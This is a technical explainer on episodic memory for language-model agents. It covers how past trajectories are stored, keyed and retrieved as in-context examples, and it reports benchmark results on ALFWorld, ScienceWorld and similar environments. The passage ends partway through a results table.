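# Episodic memory in language-model agents: storing and retrieving past examples for sequential decisions

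## Agents, episodes and learning from examples in the prompt

A language model, which generates text from text, becomes an agent when a program carries out its output as an action in some environment, returns the result as an observation, and repeats this until a task ends. The agent keeps nothing from earlier tasks unless someone retrains it or puts something about them in its prompt (the text it receives as input). Episodic memory is one remedy. The program stores records of earlier attempts in a memory bank, searches the bank for attempts that resemble the present task, and places a few of them in the prompt as worked examples. In the simplest arrangement the bank is frozen, meaning that someone fills it beforehand and the agent only reads it. A growing bank also takes in the agent's new attempts as it works.

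### The agent loop

Suppose an agent has to put a heated mug on a shelf. It is in a simulated household from *ALFWorld* (2020), by Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, which it can explore entirely through text. The first observation lists the furniture. *ARLArena* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning for agents, reproduces one opening in which the room holds, among other things, thirteen cabinets, a countertop, a fridge, a microwave and three shelves. The text mentions no small objects, so the agent has to search for the mug. It writes "go to countertop 1" and the reply lists mug 1. It takes the mug, goes to the microwave, opens it if it is closed, heats the mug, goes to shelf 1 and puts the mug there.

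The wording of commands matters. Shridhar and colleagues' paper uses "put" for the last step, whereas the prompt in *LifeMem* (2026), a system for reusing experience, requires "move" and allows no other format. When a command fails, ALFWorld replies "Nothing happens" without explaining why, so an old record with the wrong verb could hurt an agent's performance.

The goal is also literal, so a cup does not count as a mug. *ECOS* (2026), a paper on training language agents, includes notes on runs of a related task in which the agent must put a heated mug in the coffee machine. In one run, the agent found the mug on a countertop, heated it, delivered it and earned a reward of 10. In another, it found only a cup, heated it and failed.

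Each of these runs is an episode, which is one attempt at one task, from the first observation to success, failure or timeout (LifeMem's prompt allows twenty steps). The written record of an episode is its trajectory. The success rate is the share of test tasks that the agent completes. ALFWorld's harder test set has 134 tasks, so one task changes the rate by about 0.75 percentage points, and differences of one or two points mean little.

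In notation close to that of Ferraz, Deffayet and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents*, the task is $g$, the observation at step $t$ is $o_t$ and the action that follows it is $a_t$. What the agent has to go on at step $t$ is the history

$$h_t = (g, o_1, a_1, \ldots, a_{t-1}, o_t),$$

and the trajectory $\tau$ is the same list carried through to the final observation $o_T$. The agent needs the history because each observation covers only its present location and the effect of its last action. A policy $\pi$ chooses the next action:

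$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\,\cdot \mid h_t, m).$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, and $m$ denotes the memory block, the text of the $K$ records retrieved into the prompt. For an agent without memory, $m$ is empty. Static retrieval searches once, at the start of the episode, and then keeps $m$ fixed, while dynamic retrieval searches again at every step.

### Changing the prompt and changing the weights

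Experience can reach a new task through either $m$ or $\theta$. The route through $m$ depends on in-context learning, in which a model changes its behaviour in response to examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. The model continues a text, so after two or three records in which an agent fetches, heats and places an object, it is likely to write another attempt along the same lines. The examples can convey the format of commands, the order of steps, or the places where mugs tend to turn up. For Qwen 2.5-7B, an open model with about seven billion weights, Ferraz and colleagues list a success rate of 29.9% on ALFWorld's unfamiliar rooms without examples and 83.6% with retrieved trajectories. Their records came from a scripted expert supplied with the environment, so the result shows how well a weak model can do with good examples, not how well it learns from its own failed attempts.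 The effect also lasts only as long as the examples stay in the prompt, and the model has to process them every time.

Somebody, or something, must pick the examples, and for that most systems use embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, produced by a model trained so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual measure of likeness is the cosine of the angle between two lists, which Hatalis, Christou and Kondapalli (2025), in *Review of Case-Based Reasoning for LLM Agents*, write for a query $q$ and a stored problem $P$ as

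$$\mathrm{sim}(q,P) = \frac{E(q)\cdot E(P)}{\lVert E(q)\rVert\,\lVert E(P)\rVert}.$$

A value of 1 means that the two lists point in the same direction. The agent's search text is called the query, and the text that represents a record in the index is called its key. Retrieval returns the $K$ records whose keys score highest. Similarity in meaning is only a proxy for usefulness. "Heat a cup" and "heat a mug" should score as similar, and a record of the first may well help with the second, but an agent that fetches a cup when asked to heat a mug fails the task.

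Fine-tuning instead changes $\theta$. In its simplest form, training continues on successful trajectories. The model sees the history up to some step and predicts the action that came next, and an optimiser adjusts the weights to make that action more probable. LoRA, a variant that needs less compute and memory, keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. On the same ALFWorld test, Ferraz and colleagues reach 94.1% with LoRA, above both retrieval and the scripted expert, which scores 89.6%. A fine-tuned model needs no examples in its prompt, but nobody can delete a single bad episode from it, and adding a new one requires more training.

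### What makes a memory episodic

The term "episodic memory" comes from psychology. In 1972 Endel Tulving distinguished memory for "temporally dated episodes or events" from semantic memory, by which he meant organised knowledge of words, concepts and rules. Remembering that the mug stood on the countertop this morning is episodic, while knowing that microwaves heat things is semantic. In *This Week's Citation Classic* (1987), Tulving called the distinction "not at all original" and credited philosophers and students of memory pathology with similar ones.

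Renoult and Rugg, in *An historical perspective on Endel Tulving's episodic-semantic distinction*, trace how Tulving's view of episodic memory changed. He first treated it as a more or less faithful record of experience, but later allowed that much remembering is inaccurate and came to regard the conscious experience of remembering as central. A bank of trajectories resembles his early view much more than his later one, because its records are verbatim and looking one up does not alter it.

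In *Position*, Pink, Wu and colleagues (2025) set out five requirements for episodic memory in language-model agents. The memory should last across any length of interaction. The agent should be able to reason explicitly about its contents, for instance to answer a direct question about them. One exposure should be enough to store something. Each memory should concern a particular occurrence, and it should include its context, such as when, where and why it happened. On their account, semantic memory has only the first two properties, procedural memory (the kind behind a practised skill) has only the first, and working memory has all of them except durability.

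A frozen bank of trajectories partly meets this standard. It lasts, and the agent can reason about a record once the record is in the prompt. Each record describes one occurrence and preserves the order of its steps, but it includes only some of the context. For example, a trajectory shows where a mug was, but usually not when the episode took place or why anyone wanted the mug. Single-shot learning happens only while somebody is filling the bank, since nothing that occurs during the test is added to it. Pink and colleagues also want more than this, including a process that gradually incorporates stored episodes into the model's weights.

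The categories overlap in practice. ECOS turns successful and failed runs into a "skill", which suggests procedural memory, but the skill for the mug task includes the instruction to take mug 1 from countertop 1. ECOS labels this instruction "task-local" because it reflects a fact about one kitchen on one occasion. In *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) treat conversion between categories as normal, with agents accumulating episodic records and distilling them through reflection into semantic facts and procedural skills.

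Huang and colleagues also separate memory that stores a user's preferences and personal facts to serve that user from memory that stores the agent's own experience to improve its performance on tasks. Much research called episodic memory concerns the first kind, or tests only whether a system can answer questions about the past. *REMem* (Shu, Jonnalagedda and colleagues, 2026) is an elaborate example. It extracts dated event summaries and facts from conversations, links them in a graph, and searches the graph to answer questions about who did what and when. On LoCoMo, a set of 1,986 questions about long synthetic conversations, a language model judge scored the better version of REMem at 77.5, against 49.7 for Mem0, a widely used memory system.

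In a test of this kind, the answer is already in the store, and the system has to find it and read it correctly. An agent looking for a mug may not find the answer there, because the mug was on countertop 1 in the old trajectory and may now be in cabinet 4. The useful part of the record is how the agent searched in the earlier episode. A system built for conversations may not help much with this. Ferraz and colleagues list Mem0 at 33.6% on ALFWorld with the same Qwen model, less than four points above no memory and fifty below plain retrieval of trajectories. They warn that the figures come from different papers with possibly different set-ups, so the comparison is loose, but a fifty-point gap is large enough to allow for some difference in set-up.

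### Case-based reasoning

Using old episodes to solve new problems is much older than language models. Aamodt and Plaza (1994), in *Case-Based Reasoning*, surveyed a field that had been doing this since the early 1980s. They illustrate the method with a physician who is reminded of a patient he treated two weeks ago and uses the earlier diagnosis and treatment as a guide. They note that this works if the two patients share important symptoms, rather than an irrelevant feature such as hair colour.

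They describe a cycle of four steps. The system retrieves one or more similar cases, reuses the old solution to propose a new one, revises the proposal by testing it and repairing what fails, and retains whatever seems worth keeping. *Memento* (2025) describes the policy of a language-model agent as nearly the same cycle. At each step, the agent draws a case $c_t$ from its memory according to the current state, the language model produces an action from the state and the case, and the agent adds the new state, action and reward to memory. An agent with a frozen memory bank skips the retain step. It still retrieves and reuses cases, and it revises in the sense that it can correct itself using feedback from the environment.

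The old systems struggled most with judging similarity and adapting old solutions. Matching cases by meaning instead of surface features required, in Aamodt and Plaza's words, "an extensive body of general domain knowledge", which people had to write down for each field. Adapting an old solution to a new problem required the same sort of knowledge. A language model already has a rough version of it, so Hatalis and colleagues leave adaptation to the model. The model receives the new problem and the retrieved cases, then writes a solution by selecting, transforming and combining parts of the old ones. This describes what the model should do, and experiments are needed to show whether a given model transforms an old solution or simply copies it.

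### Episodic control

The second ancestor comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. The return is the total reward from some step to the end of the episode, with later rewards possibly counting for less. Deep reinforcement learning estimates the return to expect from each action with a neural network and improves the network slowly, over millions of steps. Blundell, Uria and colleagues (2016), in *Model-Free Episodic Control*, tried a lookup table instead. For each state $s$ and action $a$ the table holds $Q(s,a)$, the highest return the agent has ever obtained after taking $a$ in $s$. When the agent meets a state that is not in the table, it averages over the $k$ most similar stored states $s^{(1)}, \ldots, s^{(k)}$:

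$$\hat{Q}(s,a) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} Q\big(s^{(i)},a\big).$$

If turning left in the three nearest states gave returns of 10, 0 and 10, the estimate for turning left is their average, 6.7. The agent computes an estimate for each available action and nearly always takes the action with the highest estimate.

On five Atari games, this method learned faster at first than the neural-network methods, though some of them later overtook it. Between 10% and 60% of the situations the agent met were exact repeats of stored ones, so these results overstate how well a table works in general. In a three-dimensional maze world, fewer than 0.1% were repeats and the method still learned quickly, so the averaging was helping there. A weakness of storing the best return ever seen is that a lucky outcome stays in the table permanently, and where chance plays a part, the agent will keep trying to repeat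 it.

Pritzel, Uria and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Episodic Control*, replaced the plain average with a weighted one, in which nearer neighbours count for more:

$$\hat{Q}(s,a) = \sum_i w_i\,Q_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{\kappa(h,h_i)}{\sum_j \kappa(h,h_j)}, \qquad \kappa(h,h_i) = \frac{1}{\lVert h-h_i\rVert^2+\delta}.$$

In these formulas $h$ is the embedding of the current state, the $h_i$ are the embeddings of its 50 nearest stored neighbours, and $\delta$ is a small constant. Each stored value $Q_i$ now combines the rewards of the next hundred steps with an estimate of what follows them, instead of being a plain return. The embedding is also learned from reward, so a few pixels can matter a lot if they decide the outcome. Across 57 Atari games, on a scale where 100% is human level, this method's median score after one million frames was 16.7%, against 12.8% for Blundell and colleagues' method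 and slightly below zero for a strong network-based method. The network-based method learned more slowly but was ahead after 40 million frames, 89.0% to 83.3%.

Language models first changed how such a system represents a situation. Earlier systems compressed pixels, whereas *Agentic Episodic Control* (2025) uses a language model to add meaning to state descriptions. In *Memory-Driven Self-Improvement for Decision Making with Large Language Models*, Yan, Ou and colleagues (2025) rebuild the method for text. A language model proposes a few actions, its encoder embeds each state-action pair, and the weighted average described above scores them. They report improvements of over 40% on familiar ALFWorld tasks and over 75% on unseen ones. However, their full method also updates the language model from the memory, so these gains can't all be attributed to the table.

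Putting whole trajectories in the prompt departs further from episodic control, which reduces each past experience to a number attached to an action. That number is useful only if the same action is available again. "Take mug 1 from countertop 1" may have a high value but be impossible in the current kitchen. A language model with the full trajectory in its prompt can instead write "take mug 2 from cabinet 4", even if the bank has never contained that action. However, the older methods had an explicit rule for weighing fifty neighbours against one another, and there is no comparable formula for how a model weighs three conflicting examples in its prompt.

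### The test environments

Most of the evidence on episodic memory for agents comes from a few environments. One of them, ALFWorld, has 3,553 training tasks of six types, such as cleaning, cooling or heating an object and putting it somewhere. It also has 140 test tasks in rooms familiar from training and 134 in unfamiliar rooms. Each episode is scored only as a success or a failure.

ScienceWorld is also a text environment. Its tasks come from an elementary-school science curriculum and are grouped into ten topics. It gives scores for partial progress, but Ferraz and colleagues count an episode as a success only if the agent gets the full score.

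In WebArena, an agent carries out tasks on working copies of familiar kinds of website, including an online shop, a discussion forum and a code-hosting service. Automatic checks examine the answer it returns or the final state of the site.

AppWorld simulates everyday apps, such as email, payments and music, filled with the data of fictional people. The agent works by writing code that operates these apps. Tests then check the apps' data, including for unrequested changes.

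In repository-level bug fixing, the agent receives a real software project and a bug report, and edits the code to fix the bug. The fix counts as successful if the project's tests then pass. SWE-bench is the best-known benchmark for this task.

Held-out tasks in such a benchmark can still closely resemble the tasks that filled the bank. Ferraz and colleagues criticize both ALFWorld and ScienceWorld for this, because their official test tasks come from the same groups as the training tasks, and they respond by keeping whole groups of harder tasks out of training. The similarity helps retrieval. A bank built from ALFWorld's training set can hold episodes from 459 heat-and-place tasks, which an agent can use on the 23 such tasks in the unfamiliar rooms.

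## How an episode is stored and found again

An episode in which an agent heated a potato can help with heating a mug only if a program stored it in a usable form and can find it among thousands of others. To store an episode, the program converts it to text, may shorten or summarise it, attaches one or more keys, and adds those keys to an index.

### What a record contains

Sarukkai, Xie and Fatahalian (2025), in *Self-Generated In-Context Examples Improve LLM Agents for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, write a trajectory as

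$$\tau = \big(g,\; p,\; \{(o_t, r_t, a_t)\}_{t=1}^{T},\; s\big).$$

$g$ is the goal, $p$ is a plan that the agent drafts before it acts, $r_t$ is the reasoning it writes before action $a_t$, and $s$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The fictional record below has this form, and its commands and replies use ALFWorld's wording, except for a shortened first observation. The goal is "put a clean mug in shelf", the plan is "find a mug, wash it at the sink, put it on a shelf", and $s = 1$.

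| Step | Observation | Reasoning | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The room contains countertop 1, microwave 1, shelf 1 and sinkbasin 1. | Mugs are often on countertops. | go to countertop 1 |
| 2 | You arrive at countertop 1. On the countertop 1, you see a knife 1, and a mug 1. | There is a mug here. | take mug 1 from countertop 1 |
| 3 | You pick up the mug 1 from the countertop 1. | I have the mug and need to wash it. | go to sinkbasin 1 |
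| 4 | You arrive at sinkbasin 1. On the sinkbasin 1, you see nothing. | I can wash the mug here. | clean mug 1 with sinkbasin 1 |
| 5 | You clean the mug 1 using the sinkbasin 1. | The mug is clean, so it can go on the shelf. | go to shelf 1 |
| 6 | You arrive at shelf 1. On the shelf 1, you see nothing. | I can put the mug down here. | move mug 1 to shelf 1 |

Real records can include detours. Ferraz and colleagues print the start of one in which the task is to put a candle in a drawer. The first command, "look", returns "you see nothing", and the second leads to a toilet with three spray bottles on it. Ferraz and colleagues store trajectories unedited, so an agent that retrieves this one also reads the detours.

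The layout of the text can greatly affect performance. By default, Ferraz and colleagues write each record in JSON, a common format for structured data, as a series of messages with observations labelled "user" and actions labelled "assistant". With two retrieved records, Qwen 2.5-7B completed 82.8% of the tasks in ALFWorld's unfamiliar rooms when the records were in JSON, but only 14.9% when they were in plain text. With five plain-text records, it completed none. Ministral 3-8B, another small open model, did about equally well with two records in either layout (51.0% and 52.2%). It is unclear why Qwen did so much worse with plain text, so anyone who changes the model should test the layout again.

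Some editing at this stage depends on the task. In InterCode-SQL, an agent must explore a database to find the query that answers a question. Sarukkai and colleagues append the correct query to the goal of each solved record, since finding it was the agent's task.

### Whole trajectories, fragments and rules

A program can store a trajectory unedited, cut it into pieces or reduce it to advice. *From Storage to Experience* (Luo, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents the options as stages of progress. "Storage" keeps one faithful entry per trajectory. In "reflection", a model criticises or corrects a trajectory before storing it, and in "experience" it compresses a group of similar trajectories into much shorter rules. Results on ALFWorld do not improve in this order. In Ferraz and colleagues' loose comparison across papers, unedited trajectories scored about twice as high as the best of the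 more elaborate memories.

Storing a whole trajectory preserves the order of the steps, the exact commands and the replies to them, so nobody has to decide in advance which of these a future task will need. On ALFWorld, Sarukkai and colleagues give their agent no list of valid commands, so it has to learn them from stored trajectories. A rule such as "wash the mug before you put it away" would not teach it to write "clean mug 1 with sinkbasin 1".

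The main drawback of storing raw trajectories is their length. An ALFWorld reply is a sentence or two, but a web page can run to thousands of tokens (the word fragments that a model processes). Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) object to raw trajectories for this reason in *PlugMem*. An agent shopping on an unfamiliar site needs to know how to search, filter and check out, and most of the text in a stored page is irrelevant to that.

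One remedy is to trim the observations and leave the sequence of steps intact. *Synapse* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2023) did this on Mind2Web, a collection of recorded tasks on real websites where the agent must predict each next step. An earlier method had shown the model the 50 page elements that a ranking model judged most relevant. *Synapse* showed five for the current page and three for each previous page. The element the agent needed was then present only 53% of the time, down from 86%, but the agent got more steps right, evidently because the extra elements had done more harm than leaving out a needed one. With GPT-3.5, trimming alone raised the share of correct steps by 32% relative to the earlier method.

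Cutting the trajectory into steps saves more space. *LDM²* (Wang, Li and Zeng, 2023) stores each step as a separate record containing the goal, a summary of what happened so far, the current observation and the action. The summary for step 3 of the mug record might be "found a mug on the countertop and picked it up". The summary is necessary because the same observation can call for different actions. An agent at the sink with a dirty mug should wash it, but should leave if the mug is already clean.

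Sarukkai and colleagues store whole trajectories and extract fragments from them at retrieval. Their program finds the step in an old trajectory that most resembles the agent's current situation and returns a window of five steps around it. If the best match in the mug record is step 3, the agent sees steps 1 to 5. A later search can retrieve step 6, in which the mug goes onto the shelf. This method requires a larger store, but the fragment size doesn't have to be chosen until retrieval.

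A fixed window can still split a subtask. Yang and colleagues avoid this by having a language model label each step with a subgoal and splitting the trajectory wherever the similarity between neighbouring subgoals falls below a threshold. The mug record would probably split into finding, washing and placing. *HiPlan* (2025) also works with subtasks, which it calls milestones. According to the paper, complete examples can introduce noise, and its agent retrieves guidance for the whole task and for the current milestone.

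Yang and colleagues then turn each segment into a rule with an intent and a prescription. For the washing segment, the intent might be "clean an object" and the prescription "take it to a sink and clean it there". Every rule keeps a link to the steps it came from, so a program can check it against the original episode. The rule omits mug 1 and countertop 1, which would be useless in another kitchen, but it also omits the exact command.

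Few studies directly compare rules with trajectories. Sarukkai and colleagues compare their results with those of AutoGuide, a system that retrieves rules together with trajectories. With 100 training tasks each, AutoGuide reached 79% on ALFWorld and their agent reached 84% using its own trajectories. This is fairly good evidence that an agent can do well without rules, though only weak evidence that rules add nothing, because the two systems used different language models and the 84% has an uncertainty of four points. Whole trajectories or windows are a sensible default where observations are as short as ALFWorld's, but some trimming or distillation is hard to avoid on the web.

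### Where the episodes come from

People can supply the first records by doing some tasks themselves, but this takes effort, so they usually supply only a few. Sarukkai and colleagues start with 18 human-provided trajectories for ALFWorld, three for each type of task, and ten for InterCode-SQL. A few good examples can have a lasting effect. After 4,000 training tasks in Wordcraft, a game in which the agent combines elements to make new ones, an agent that began with a handful of human examples and then collected its own successes was still ahead of one that began with an empty bank.

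A scripted expert, a hand-written program that solves the tasks, can produce thousands of records with very little effort. But few environments outside research come with one, and it isn't always reliable. Ferraz and colleagues divide ALFWorld's task types into easy ones and hard ones, such as heating or cooling an object before placing it. The expert completed 97.5% of the easy training tasks but only 62.2% of the 1,805 hard ones. Its records also contain only observations and actions, so someone has to add plans or reasoning afterwards before a search can match on them.

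A stronger language model can replace the expert. Ferraz and colleagues tested this by running Ministral 3-8B, without fine-tuning, on the same hard tasks with different banks. The table shows its success rate with each bank.

| Source of the records | ALFWorld, hard tasks | ScienceWorld, hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No records | 0.0% | 4.7% |
| Scripted expert | 44.3% | 20.3% |
| Stronger model | 44.3% | 26.6% |
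| Agent's own first attempts | 0.0% | 7.8% |
| Own first attempts and scripted expert | 34.4% | 17.2% |
| Own first attempts and stronger model | 55.7% | 18.2% |

The stronger model was a much larger member of the Qwen 2.5 family. It succeeded in 68.6% of its ALFWorld episodes, a little more often than the scripted expert, and its records helped just as much as the expert's. On ScienceWorld, its bank did at least as well with 165 records as the expert's did with 1,254. The ALFWorld test has only 61 hard tasks and the ScienceWorld test only 64, so the six-point difference on ScienceWorld may be chance. Still, nothing here suggests that a bank needs a scripted expert.

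The agent's own runs are the most convenient source, because they include its reasoning and describe situations it gets into. However, an agent that rarely succeeds has few good runs to store. For example, all 61 of Ministral's first attempts on the hard ALFWorld tasks failed. GPT-4o-mini, the model Sarukkai and colleagues use, completes 73% of ALFWorld's test tasks with the 18 human-provided examples, so it can gather successes quickly. After it had worked through about 3,500 training tasks and stored the successful runs, it completed 89% of the test tasks. The bank of examples was also much larger by then, so the comparison does not show whether the agent's own runs are better or worse than human ones.

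### Why failed runs are hard to use

Suppose an agent has to put a heated mug on the shelf. It searches two cabinets, finds a cup on the countertop, heats it and puts it on the shelf, and the episode ends in failure. Its only mistake was taking a cup instead of a mug. The record marks the whole attempt as a failure without identifying the wrong step, so a reader has to work out which one it was. ALFWorld returns "Nothing happens" when a command doesn't work, but that message doesn't help here because the command to take the cup worked.

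Sarukkai and colleagues store only successful runs because of what they call the credit attribution problem. An agent can simply imitate a successful run, but with a failed run, someone must first separate the good parts from the bad, then get the agent to copy the good parts and avoid the bad ones. A successful run can still contain mistakes, since an agent can recover from them.

Labeling failed trajectories as failures does not solve the problem by itself. Ferraz and colleagues put them under a separate prompt heading that marks them as unsuccessful. In the experiment above, the bank of first attempts held Ministral's own failures on the tasks it was retrying, yet it still completed none of those tasks. When they added these failures to the other banks, ALFWorld success fell by about ten points with the expert's records and rose by about eleven with the stronger model's. ScienceWorld success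 fell in both cases. It is hard to see a consistent benefit in these figures, although fine-tuning a model to use retrieved records can change the results.

Comparing two attempts at the same task narrows the search for the mistake. Wang and colleagues' agent explores several branches of a task and keeps the one with the highest reward. If that branch earns a higher reward than the agent's ordinary attempt, a language model compares the two and identifies the decisive step, and the program stores the better run from that step onwards. In the mug example, the model would have a successful run in which the agent kept searching until it found a mug, so the step where the two runs diverge would be easy to spot. The method still depends on the model identifying the right step, and it needs a successful attempt for comparison.

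Other systems keep failures in some form. The 2024 survey *Understanding the planning of LLM agents* describes agents that retrieve both "positive and negative memories" when they plan. A critique written at the end of a failed episode ("that was a cup, and the task asked for a mug") would be more useful than the bare trajectory if the critic identified the cause correctly.

### Keys, queries and the top-K rule

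For a query $q$ and stored key embeddings $e_1, \ldots, e_N$, one for each of the $N$ records, the top-K rule is

$$(\tau^{1}, \ldots, \tau^{K}) = \underset{1 \le i \le N}{\operatorname{arg\,topK}}\; \mathrm{sim}\big(E(q),\, e_i\big).$$

The similarity need not be the cosine. Ferraz and colleagues use the dot product, and Zheng and colleagues use Euclidean distance, where smaller is better. The choice makes no difference if every embedding has length 1, because the dot product is then the cosine, and the squared distance is

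$$\lVert E(q) - e_i \rVert^2 = 2 - 2\cos\big(E(q), e_i\big),$$

which falls as the cosine rises. All three give the same ranking.

The choice of text to embed matters more. For some records, the goal alone is enough of a key. *Open-Ended Instructable Embodied Agents with Memory-Augmented Large Language Models* (2023) introduces HELPER, a household agent whose records pair an instruction with a short program that carries it out. HELPER searches these records by instruction. For Mind2Web, Zheng and colleagues add the website's name and domain to the task description. *JARVIS-1* (2023) describes an agent that also takes images as input, and its keys combine the task with the observation at the time of storage.

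Episodes are often hard to tell apart by goal alone. ALFWorld generates its goals from templates, so a large bank contains many episodes with nearly identically worded goals. Ferraz and colleagues found that ties were common when they searched by task description, so the record the agent sees depends on an arbitrary tie-breaking rule. For dynamic retrieval, they used the trajectory so far as the query and complete trajectories as keys. This takes more of the situation into account, but early in an episode it compares the start of one attempt with the whole of another.

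### Searching with several keys

Sarukkai and colleagues keep the parts of a record separate and compare each with its counterpart in the present episode. If $M$ is the set of keys in use, drawn from goal, plan, observation and reasoning, the score of a record is the average similarity:

$$S(\tau) = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m \in M} \cos\big(E(q_m),\, E(\tau_m)\big).$$

Suppose the task is "put a heated mug on the shelf", the bank holds three records, and the program searches by goal and first observation. The similarity scores below are made up.

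| Goal of the stored record | Goal similarity | Observation similarity | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a clean mug on the shelf | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Heat a potato and put it on the table | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Examine a book under the lamp | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.40 |

The clean-mug record scores much higher. It has the same object, the same destination and a similar room, but its agent uses the sink, not the microwave. The potato record has the wrong object and destination, but it includes the heating step that the clean-mug record lacks. With $K = 1$, the agent sees how to find a mug and where to put it, but has to work out the heating itself or, worse, copies the example and washes the mug. With $K = 2$, it has everything it needs if it can combine the two records. The average measures how similar two episodes are, so it can give a low score to a record that shows a step the agent would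 otherwise get wrong.

A bank built from all of ALFWorld's training tasks would probably include an episode in which the agent heats a mug, so the problem would not arise. It becomes serious when the bank is small or the new task combines steps in a way that no stored episode does.

Other keys can help. A plan for the new task would mention heating, which should raise the potato record's score. On ALFWorld, Sarukkai and colleagues also use the task type as a key, which would favour the potato record because both tasks are of the heat-and-place type. They took this key from an earlier system and otherwise avoid building knowledge of a particular environment into their agent. Most real tasks do not come labelled with a type.

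### Searching inside the agent loop

The agent in Sarukkai and colleagues' paper plans once and then alternates between reasoning and acting, with searches in between. For the heated mug, an episode would run as follows:

1. The program searches by goal and shows the agent the goals and plans of the best records, without their steps. The agent writes a plan: find a mug, heat it, put it on the shelf.
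2. The program searches by goal, plan and first observation, and returns windows of steps. The agent reads them and writes its first reasoning, perhaps "I should check the countertop for a mug".
3. The program searches by goal, plan and this reasoning. With the new windows in its prompt, the agent chooses the action "go to countertop 1".
4. The environment replies. The agent reasons about the reply with the same windows still in its prompt, and the program then searches again with the new reasoning before the agent acts.

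The last two steps repeat until the episode ends, so an episode of $n$ steps takes $n + 2$ searches. Sarukkai and colleagues limited ALFWorld episodes to 30 steps, which means at most 32 searches. Although the program compares each query with every stored record, all the database work, including the embeddings, took less than 5% of the computing time. Calls to the language model took most of the rest.

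After the first step, the agent's reasoning replaces the observation as a key. An ALFWorld observation is mostly a list of furniture and objects, and it looks much the same whether the agent's task is to heat a mug or wash one. The reasoning includes what the agent is trying to do. A general-purpose embedding model also handles the reasoning's ordinary prose better than the unusual output of some environments.

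The paper describes one detail of the scoring in two ways, and that detail affects how much the agent's reasoning can change the result. In the text, the program averages the similarities over all the keys. Suppose the agent has picked up the mug and writes "I need to heat it". This thought scores 0.86 against a step in the potato record and 0.60 against the closest step in the clean-mug record. Averaging these scores with the goal similarities from the table gives 0.76 for the potato record and 0.74 for the clean-mug record, so the potato record, which is the heating example, moves to the top.

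In the pseudocode, the program first chooses $K$ trajectories by goal and plan alone, then uses the reasoning to find the best step within each. If the first stage leaves out the potato record, the second cannot retrieve it. Sarukkai and colleagues retrieve six trajectories at a time on ALFWorld, which makes such an omission less likely, but in a large bank, near-copies of the clean-mug episode could still fill all six places.

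### Early systems

In 2023, web agents typically used examples that someone had assigned to each task by hand. Zheng and colleagues replaced this with a similarity search over whole trajectories. On MiniWoB++, a set of small web tasks, their program retrieves the three nearest examples, finds the most common task type among them, and shows the agent all the examples of that type. The agent completed 99.2% of its attempts across 64 kinds of task, with demonstrations from only 48 of them. On Mind2Web, retrieval added the least to the improvement. Trimming the pages raised the share of correct steps by 32% over the earlier method, adding complete trajectories brought the gain to 50%, and adding retrieval brought it to 56%.

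ExpeL, by Zhao and colleagues, added general rules. According to Sarukkai and colleagues, it extracts these rules from a set of training trajectories and applies them to separate test tasks. Zhao and colleagues also supplied the 18 ALFWorld trajectories that Sarukkai and colleagues use to start their bank.

Wang and colleagues, also in 2023, indexed individual steps by situation without using embeddings. A language model sorts the goals into types and then sorts the observations within each type. The agent looks up the type of its goal, then the type of its observation. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the agent bought a fully suitable product in 40.8% of 500 tests, compared with 29.6% for a standard prompt with complete examples. But complete examples that included written reasoning reached 39.6%, only six purchases fewer. The method also splits the memory into batches, makes a full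 attempt with each batch and has the model choose the best attempt, so the step-level records may not account for all of even the improvement over the standard prompt.

Sarukkai and colleagues credit two systems from 2024 for the remaining parts of the loop described above. They took the window of steps around the most similar moment from RAP, by Kagaya and colleagues, and the idea of searching by the agent's reasoning from TRAD, by Zhou and colleagues. They also point out that RAP makes several passes over the same set of tasks, so it can learn from some test tasks before its final score, which makes its results a poor guide to performance on new tasks.

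## How many examples to show, and when to replace them

A single retrieved record may be a poor match or a failed attempt. Retrieving more records reduces that risk but gives the model a longer prompt to sort through. The program must also either keep the same records for the whole episode or search again as the agent's situation changes. Ferraz and colleagues tested both choices with a frozen bank and did not change the models' weights, so any change in success comes from the text in the prompt.

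### The experiment

The records were the scripted expert's attempts, including failed ones, at ALFWorld's training tasks and at 3,589 ScienceWorld tasks. In ALFWorld, the easy tasks are placing an object, cleaning an object before placing it, and examining one under a lamp. The hard ones involve heating an object, cooling one, or placing two. ScienceWorld's hard tasks include growing fruit and testing whether materials conduct electricity.

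For each environment, Ferraz and colleagues built one bank with all the records, one with only records of easy tasks and one with only records of hard tasks. They retrieved one, two or four records, either once per episode or before every action. They tested on the 134 tasks in ALFWorld's unfamiliar rooms and on 149 ScienceWorld tasks.

The prompt listed the general form of each command, such as "heat (object) with (receptacle)", but not the commands valid at each moment, which some other researchers provide. In early trials, leaving these out lowered the performance of agents without memory by about 15%. The agent also had to reply with a single command and no written reasoning. Both restrictions help explain why the agents do so badly without memory. An agent that reasons before it acts might gain less from retrieval.

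### Success as K rises

The table shows percentage success rates with static retrieval from the full bank. Llama 3.1-8B and Gemma 3-4B are small open models from Meta and Google. Qwen 2.5-7B-1M is a version of Qwen 2.5-7B trained further on very long inputs.

| Model | ALFWorld, K = 0 | K = 1 | K = 2 | K = 4 | ScienceWorld, K = 0 | K = 1 | K = 2 | K = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3-8B | 4.5 | 39.3 | 51.0 | 64.2 | 10.4 | 26.6 | 34.7 | 33.6 |
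| Llama 3.1-8B | 7.5 | 23.1 | 41.0 | 47.8 | 7.4 | 18.1 | 23.5 | 26.2 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 0.7 | 12.7 | 11.9 | 20.9 | 2.0 | 3.4 | 5.1 | 8.1 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 29.9 | 67.2 | 82.8 | 83.6 | 2.0 | 12.1 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B-1M | 5.2 | 61.9 | 62.7 | 81.3 | 3.4 | 11.4 | 17.5 | 23.5 |

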